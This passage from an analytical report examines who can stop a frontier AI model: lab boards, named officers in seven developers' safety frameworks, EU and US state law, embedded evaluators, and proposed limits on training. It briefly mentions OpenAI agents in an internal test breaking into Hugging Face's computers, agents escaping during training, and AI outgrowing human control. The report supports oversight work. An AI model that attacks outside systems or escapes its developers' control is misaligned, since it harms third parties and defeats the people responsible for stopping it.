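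WilmerHale's findings support this criticism. According to OpenAI's summary of them, the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying important stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They also did not expect the decision to destabilise the company.

The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Altman organised an effective campaign within hours even without warning, and a warning would have given him more time. But they could have kept the plan secret until the vote and still prepared a detailed explanation for staff to read that afternoon. They could also have agreed on a successor who was willing to stay, and planned the call to Microsoft. Murati, their first choice, had her own concerns about Altman, so with more preparation they might have kept at least some executives on their side.

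*OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues instead that the non-profit's protections were "unable to withstand the unfettered force of raw money power". On this view, a better explanation for the dismissal would have given the directors a few more days at most, because employees and Microsoft had too much to lose.

The execution argument better explains the speed of the collapse. The directors never gave the staff a detailed case against Altman, so nobody knows how many would have accepted it. But even if the directors had prepared well, Microsoft could still have hired the people who disagreed. A board in the same position today would need to persuade enough of the staff to stay, or get its largest partner to promise not to recruit them during a dispute. The directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust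 would face a similar problem if they dismissed Dario Amodei, since competitors would be keen to hire Anthropic's researchers.

### After the reinstatement

Weeks after the dismissal, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, according to Fortune (2024). An observer cannot block a decision but usually hears about it early, so it would have been harder for the board to surprise Microsoft again. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

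WilmerHale reviewed the directors' complaints about Altman, and OpenAI released a summary of the findings but no full report. Mowshowitz, drawing on the New Yorker, criticises the inquiry for focusing on possible crimes rather than the broader question of Altman's honesty. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the inquiry. A person with direct knowledge told the New Yorker that this was "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought continuing doubts about the inquiry could make a second one necessary.

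In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024). He was no longer a member when the committee became independent that September.

Aschenbrenner's case suggests that it could still be risky for staff to take a concern to the directors. After a serious security incident, he shared with the board a memo he had written about weak protection against espionage. He says that OpenAI gave him an official warning for sharing it, questioned him about his loyalty and his conduct during the November crisis, and later told him that the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information, which he disputes. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of Aschenbrenner's account more than a week after it became public, but it is still only his version of events. If it is accurate, OpenAI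 punished an employee for giving its directors the kind of information they would need to decide whether to stop a model's training or release.

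## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google does not name the people who make the final decision on a dangerous model. Meta names two officers whose powers overlap, and Microsoft and Amazon leave the decision to groups of senior executives. California requires large developers to describe the internal governance behind their safety frameworks, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, but a company can do so without identifying anyone who has the authority to stop a model.

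### Google's "appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google published version 3.1 on 17 April, and it was still the latest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or automated AI research. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

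Suppose Google trains an agent that can do much of the work of Google's researchers. Staff test the agent before its first release outside the company. If it has reached a Critical Capability Level, they develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case. Google can release the agent only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

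Google does not identify this function in the framework, or explain who sits on it or what happens if its members disagree. The February 2025 version was more specific, giving three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 adds a governance section, but it is one short paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review that otherwise describes the update as an improvement, calls the section "thin".

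In a separate progress report, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This is probably the governance function for releases, though the framework never mentions the forum. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council offers Google's board and management "perspectives and recommendations", so it cannot stop a model.

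What Google must approve depends on the kind of danger and on what it plans to do with the model:

| Planned step | Model past a misuse threshold (weapons, cyber, manipulation) | Model past an AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside Google | Risk review and adequate security | Risk review and adequate security |
| High-risk use by staff | Adequate security | Risk review and adequate security |
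| Further development | Adequate security | Adequate security |

High-risk internal use includes letting a model automate AI research or build Google's security infrastructure. The research agent would therefore need approval before employees could use it for that work, which is a strength of the framework. Google leaves internal use out of its risk review for misuse because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might abuse a model.

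Google has much weaker controls on training. The risk review does not apply to further development, and Google usually checks for new capabilities after a post-training run ends. If a run produced a dangerous agent halfway through, it might not reach an approval point for weeks. The review could also exclude internal tests, because Google defines internal deployment as a release to employees. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in this kind of test.

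Development does depend on adequate security for the model's weights, but Google can meet that condition by reaching the security level it recommends for the threshold or by judging that its existing protection is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models. Google recommends its highest level of protection for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. If a competitor protected its models poorly, Google could therefore have a reason to continue development with weaker protection than it recommends.

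Google may also consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If a similar public model has few safeguards against misuse, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Under Anthropic's policy, a decision that relies heavily on this argument goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google's framework has no such rule, so the unnamed function can accept the argument without referring the decision to anyone else.

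The thresholds leave that function a lot of discretion. A model reaches Google's first AI research threshold if its use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no figure for this, whereas Anthropic specifies a doubling. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated. That may well be right, but two companies with the same evidence could reach different conclusions under these definitions.

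Google names no emergency procedure for halting a model. When a model comes close to a Critical Capability Level, it crosses an alert threshold and staff prepare a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If new evidence after release materially changes a safety case, that evidence goes back to the governance function. Google does not say that anyone is responsible for withdrawing the model during that review.

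Without the committee's name and membership, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for getting the product out on time. Google could defend the vague wording by arguing that large companies reorganise often, so a framework that named a committee would soon be out of date. But it could publish these details separately and update them as they change.

### A laboratory inside a larger company

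Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can presumably stop his own staff's work, as any division head can. But he answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could order the work to resume or move it to another part of the company. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which has authority over the whole group. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have control because they have long held a majority of its votes between them.

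Stopping a model could also affect products that the division does not run. Rijo points out that Gemini writes advertising copy and answers questions in Google Search. Withdrawing a released version would therefore require help from the teams behind those products, who might reasonably ask for time to switch to an older model. An independent laboratory has paying customers to consider, but its chief executive does not have to persuade a superior whose main business relies on the model.

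In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz writes that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that something like its present military work would not happen. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, says he tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. These accounts come from critics of the deal, and the dispute was about a customer rather than the training or release of a model. Still, it suggests that a condition agreed at a sale is poor protection if the buyer later controls both the laboratory and the decision whether to honour the condition.

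Google DeepMind also benefits from belonging to Google, whose advertising brings in enough money to survive a long delay to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic need growth from their models to pay for computing power. A safety-minded management could use that freedom. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it offered access to the US government first and planned to collect testers' feedback before opening the model to the public. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said capabilities at this level needed a gradual rollout. The gradual rollout is evidence of caution among Google's leaders, but they chose it themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone else could have imposed it.

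### Meta's two officers

Meta published the second version of its framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released its Muse Spark model. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework now covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical and biological risks. Outsiders had no chance to question the framework before Meta first relied on it, because Meta published it at the same time as the report justifying the release.

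Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first test a model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate its risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". Staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Research and product teams review that assessment, sometimes with specialists from elsewhere in the company, before anyone decides whether to release the model.

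Meta describes the deployment decision in two ways. In one passage, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" may ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the model. In another, deployment happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The simplest way to reconcile them is that either officer can require more tests or safeguards, but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. If "or" also applies to approval, either officer's consent is enough, and the director could not block a release that the Chief AI Officer wanted.

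The director is in a weak position on either reading, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and controls the director's resources. In 2025, Meta made Alexandr Wang its Chief AI Officer and head of its superintelligence laboratory. Like Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, he would be judging the risks of models that his own organisation builds.

Some of Meta's tests stop a release without waiting for either officer to decide. Staff give the model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If its chance of succeeding at least once reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not carry out the planned deployment until harder tests are complete. A model needs only about a 13% chance of success on each independent attempt to reach that score:

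1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

This trigger is cautious and puts the burden on those who want to release the model. The harder tests leave more room for judgement. Meta's example of a high-risk result is a model breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

Meta has changed the wording of its main promise about training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Meta's first framework contained the words "we will stop development" for a model with a critical risk that Meta could not mitigate. The second version replaces that promise with a measure headed "Develop with Mitigations". Meta now says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only if it has completed its risk assessments and put effective safeguards in place.

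The practical difference may be small, since a company that is allowed to continue only under certain conditions has to stop when it cannot meet them. But the new version does not assign anyone to decide during a run whether the conditions are met, or to stop the run if they are not. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to consider cost when making a decision about catastrophic risk.

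Meta lists internal use as a type of deployment, so its approval process seems to cover it. The company also plans to assess catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and give the authorities summaries where appropriate. It describes its incident response programme as a way to identify and report incidents, but does not name anyone who may shut a model down.

A Meta employee who disagrees with a decision has limited options. When Meta published the second version of the framework, it was still developing a channel for reporting breaches. Every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, and the wording makes no exception for complaints about that officer. Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches in good faith or refuse to do anything unlawful. This promise does not clearly cover an employee who refuses to continue a lawful but dangerous training run.

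After going through this process, Meta reported in July 2026 that its safeguards had reduced Muse Spark 1.1's remaining risk to moderate or lower in every area, and gave that as its reason for releasing the model (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

### The Muse delay and the founder's votes

Meta has also delayed a Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In September 2026, he cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He was presumably arguing that a responsible company can hold back a particular model without an agreement among its competitors.

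The delay is some evidence for that argument, because Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors and had reasons to release quickly. But Zuckerberg supported the decision, so the delay does not show whether the Chief AI Officer, or anyone else at Meta, could have delayed the model against Zuckerberg's wishes.

Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk founded and controls xAI, which became part of his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Both chief executives can choose most or all of the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

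A board acts by vote, so one independent director could not stop a training run alone. If five of nine directors wanted to halt a run and the founder did not, ordinary American company law would let the five pass a resolution ordering the halt, and even dismiss the founder as chief executive. His shares would not entitle him to give orders to staff, but he could use his shareholder votes to replace the five at the next annual meeting, or sooner if the company's rules let shareholders act between meetings. The new directors could then restart the run.

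The halt might therefore last for days or months, depending on those rules and on whether staff obeyed the board. That could be long enough to contain an escaped agent or complete a missing test, but not to keep a model off the market for good. The directors would also know beforehand that they would probably lose their seats over the vote, so the founder might never have to use his power to remove them.

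Meta's other shareholders could sue if its founder harmed the company for his own benefit, but a court would act slowly and consider harm to the company, not the public. Meta also has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which fills most board seats without the founders' votes.

Founder control can also make a stop last longer. If Zuckerberg withheld a model for a year, investors could sell their shares but could not remove him. A chief executive without such control might give in to investors much sooner. This control helps safety if the founder is cautious, but there is almost no remedy if he isn't.

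### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared these three companies' frameworks as of December 2025. It found that all three include conditions for halting deployment, but only Microsoft's includes conditions for halting development.

Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. It describes each level in words because it wants to stay flexible while the science is young. For example, a model is rated high for weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who wants to build a known biological weapon. Staff then recommend whether to deploy the model, and executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. The executives can choose anyone as a delegate. Microsoft's policy, quoted earlier, promises a pause if safeguards fall short. The promise covers training, but Microsoft does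 not give any particular officer the power to order the pause.

At Amazon, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. Under the company's 2025 framework, the team that runs the tests reports the result to senior leadership, which must approve the safeguards before release. Senior leadership is separate from the developers, but the term might mean the chief executive or several executives below him, so outsiders can't tell which of them could block a release.

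Amazon sets no condition for halting development, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of dangers. The list includes automated AI research, which a company can carry out with a model it never sells. xAI has the same problem with loss of control, because an agent could escape during training, before a rule about release had any effect.

xAI relies more than most developers on numerical benchmarks. A number leaves less room for argument about whether a model has crossed a line, but someone still has to act on the result, and xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". In its 2025 framework it planned to appoint a risk owner for each main area of risk, without giving the risk owners authority to block a model.

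The same framework does, however, allow for the complete temporary shutdown of a system if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Perez found nothing like this in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. But the shutdown is optional, and xAI does not specify who may order it. In practice that person is probably Musk or someone he trusts.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a shareholder with a majority of the votes, so their directors could replace a chief executive who ignored a serious danger without expecting one person to reverse the decision. But the directors oversee many businesses besides frontier models, and they might hear about a training run only after something had gone wrong.

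### The seven developers compared

Every company's board has general authority over management, so the "Who can overrule?" column lists only more specific powers and the effect of founder control. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI reflect their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Who recommends? | Who decides? | Who can overrule? | Are training and internal use covered? | Is there an emergency procedure? |
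|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who draft and criticise the Risk Report | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Both | No procedure for ending a run |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or a delegate | Board can reverse decisions; its safety committee can halt a release | Major internal agents, and training at Critical | Fast-track review; separate rules tell teams to pause after serious alerts |
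| Google DeepMind | Staff who assess the remaining risk | Unnamed "governance function"; Launch Review forum for releases | Nobody named | High-risk internal use for AI research risks; only security conditions for training | None named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Chief AI Officer, possibly also the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named; Zuckerberg controls the board | Both, with conditions on training at critical risk | Incident response, with no named person who can stop a model |
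| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named | Promise to pause development | No named person who can order a pause |
| Amazon | Testing team | "Senior leadership" | Nobody named | No condition for halting training | No named person who can stop a model |
| xAI | Planned risk owners | Nobody named | Nobody named; Musk has control | No condition for halting training | Optional full shutdown, with no named decision-maker |

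None of the seven frameworks explicitly lets a named officer other than the chief executive end a training run alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Meta's Chief AI Officer come closest, since each can withhold an approval that some plans need, but both work for the chief executive they would be opposing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only body in the table outside management with explicit power to halt a release whatever the cause of the danger. At the other six companies, an employee would usually have to persuade a majority of the board to stop a release that the chief executive supported, and at Meta and xAI the chief executive could then replace that majority.

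## Who can stop a company from outside

A public authority could stop a model even if everyone inside the company wanted to continue, because a founder who controls the votes can replace directors but not regulators. Most of the powers that exist today apply only to models already on the market. The European Commission can have such a model withdrawn in the EU, while the main American state laws require developers to describe their safety procedures and report incidents. In November 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic proposed a law that would also let the government block training, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that the companies would agree among themselves.

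### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

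The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Under Article 101, the fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had $35 billion of revenue in the year to September, so 3% would be about $1 billion.

A typical case would go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information (Article 91). A panel of independent scientists can prompt it to look at a model by sending an alert about a specific risk (Article 90).
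2. If the documents are not enough, or if the model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code (Article 92).
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
4. The provider gets a chance to respond before the Commission acts, normally at least ten working days, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency (Article 94).
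5. The Commission asks for the restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The Act expressly requires testing only before the Commission demands measures against a systemic risk, and the dialogue is optional. An urgent restriction could therefore skip some of these steps. As far as is publicly known, the Commission did not restrict or withdraw any model in the first four months.

The Commission cannot use this power to stop a training run, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Officials may still hear about the run, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. An internal test of an unreleased model would also fall outside Article 93, even if its agents broke into another company's computers. A company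 could also go on selling a withdrawn model outside the EU.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they govern its use internally and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

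SB 53 does not let any official halt a model. It requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so a promise to pause there has some legal force. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and leaving the 16,384-GPU cluster described earlier idle for a few days would cost more than that, so the fine would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to pause a large run.

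Developers can also choose which promises to put in the legal document. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may instead want to revise its own policy without changing a legal filing each time, but the effect on enforcement is the same.

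New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law, but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 also sets requirements for developers' internal governance but gives no official the power to halt a model.

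Other authorities can still act. The federal government issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, both of which were already in use. A state can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could in principle lead to one, and an injunction could cover a training run. But the state would have to persuade a judge, who would probably need time to understand contested technical evidence. California and Delaware also obtained commitments when OpenAI restructured, but these mainly strengthen a committee inside the company.

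### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

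The accord could affect training indirectly, because an auditor who examines internal controls may find a problem long before release. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore its auditor without breaking the law. The board committee has no more power than the full board, and founders control the boards of Meta and xAI.

Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think it is enough. He argues that even one company can put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

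### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators had previously relied on what a company chose to send them, which made it hard to notice what was missing.

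Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access in October, starting with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

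Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. For now, it has weaker publication rights than METR, though Anthropic has said it may expand them after the review.

These rights had to be negotiated. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which could discourage an evaluator from being too critical. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts model access and computing credits from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid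 slowdown calls, research group says*. This support is a much weaker incentive to be lenient than a fee, but METR's work would be harder if companies stopped cooperating.

The published terms don't let METR halt a training run, restrict a model or delay a release. METR can report its findings to Anthropic's staff and the public, but someone else has to act on them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He thinks six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic could answer this by admitting more evaluators. A bigger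 difference is that bank examiners, unlike METR, work for a public authority that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Before the embedded arrangement began, METR had started a separate project to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October and used data on training runs and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and staff interviews.

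They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Measured by Anthropic's own capability index, the rate was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

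Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling, which is well inside both ranges, so METR's figures cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the public version of the August report understated how fast research was accelerating. Without an outside reviewer, investors and legislators would have had no independent reason to doubt the public version.

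The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but defended them because details of the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without publishing it.

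METR published its review of the Risk Report on 5 November, almost four months after the mid-July date the review covered. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, with training runs that ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic therefore probably finished two models while METR was studying it. Embedded staff should be able to report sooner, but even a prompt report would not delay the next training run.

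METR's reports may still have had some influence on Anthropic, which announced five days after their publication that it had met the threshold. McCandlish had already promised an account of where the company stood, so METR may have affected the timing more than the conclusion, or may have affected neither.

### A law that could block training

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five principles. Two of them would let the government stop a training run:

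| Principle | What the law would require | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | It delays the start until the assessment is complete |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or organisations they license test models, and the government may block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Yes, after a defined administrative process |
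| Embedded evaluators | Developers give outsiders employee-like access | No |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors | No, it limits what the finished model may do |
| Pacing | The government blocks training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Yes |

Under the second principle, the government would have to find a risk and complete its procedure before it could stop anything. A training run might finish in the meantime unless the law also allowed a temporary halt. The fifth principle can work as an approval point if the developer has to show that its safety has improved before starting a run.

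The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A new model would have to wait before it was used in research on the next one, which would give people time to study it. The wait would apply even if no one had noticed a danger, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the agency did nothing, the model could be used in that research once the wait ended. Anthropic is already trying a shorter, 14-day version on itself.

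How much the wait would slow progress depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose a new model needs 90 days of research to produce its successor. Without a wait, a company gets about four generations a year (365 ÷ 90). With a wait of 60 to 90 days, each generation takes 150 to 180 days, so the company gets about 2 to 2.4 a year. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

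Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and does not want it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts the first two principles as they stand. He argues that developers already test their models and that a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. The power to block a model partly addresses this, if officials would use it against a company whose report met those requirements.

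### Limits agreed between companies

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on "common limits" to how capable their models may become. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

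Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Over a test text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower number means better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. If he uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2 (e^0.69), which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from.

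A perplexity limit would apply directly to training, because engineers can track perplexity during a pretraining run and could stop the run before it crossed the limit. Developers often can't test for dangerous capabilities until the model is closer to finished.

But companies would have trouble comparing their numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 70 on the same passage, which one divides into 100 tokens and the other into 140. Their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same test text.

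The measure also describes the base model, before later training. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki acknowledged that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more dangerous during reinforcement learning without crossing the limit, which is presumably why he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

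On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even an AI with perfectly human values could escape people's control if they could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

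Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They also give governments no particular role. Pachocki left similar gaps, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman themselves complain that a company that stops alone cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped too, and an agreement without inspections would not solve that problem. Amodei called the perplexity measure a step towards a common yardstick, so a law could eventually adopt OpenAI's limits and enforce them.

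### Regulators, incumbents and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. An official might block a model for political reasons or out of fear of blame. Amodei's proposal does require a defined process before the government blocks a model, and a company could presumably challenge the decision in court. A fixed waiting period also leaves officials less discretion than a general power to refuse. Still, a company could lose its place in the market during a long court case over a wrongly blocked model.

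The officials' lack of accountability also has to be compared with that of the people who decide now. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He distrusts Amodei's power over the technology as much as Le Pogam distrusts the regulator's, and he considers that a reason for public rules.

Le Pogam also argues that companies rich enough to employ many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the evaluators such a law would license have close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Its evidence falls well short of supporting its claim that Anthropic and its circle control these evaluators. A law could easily require evaluators to have no such ties.

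Regulating frontier models could reduce competition or increase it. Rules that apply only to the most capable models don't affect small companies until they approach the frontier, when the cost of compliance might stop them from catching up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most and give its competitors time to close the gap.

Trump has cited competition from China as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait of two to three months delayed American progress by its full length, two to six waits would eliminate a lead of that size. He proposes slowing China down too, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad and protecting American models from theft. His case for waiting therefore depends on those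 controls working. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, which would leave more time for caution.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the risk that a regulator approves a dangerous model by mistake, but someone would still have to judge when a model had become too powerful, probably before it finished training.

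Democrats made large gains in the November elections, which makes some kind of AI law more likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts a clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

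## The stops of 2026: who decided and how long each took

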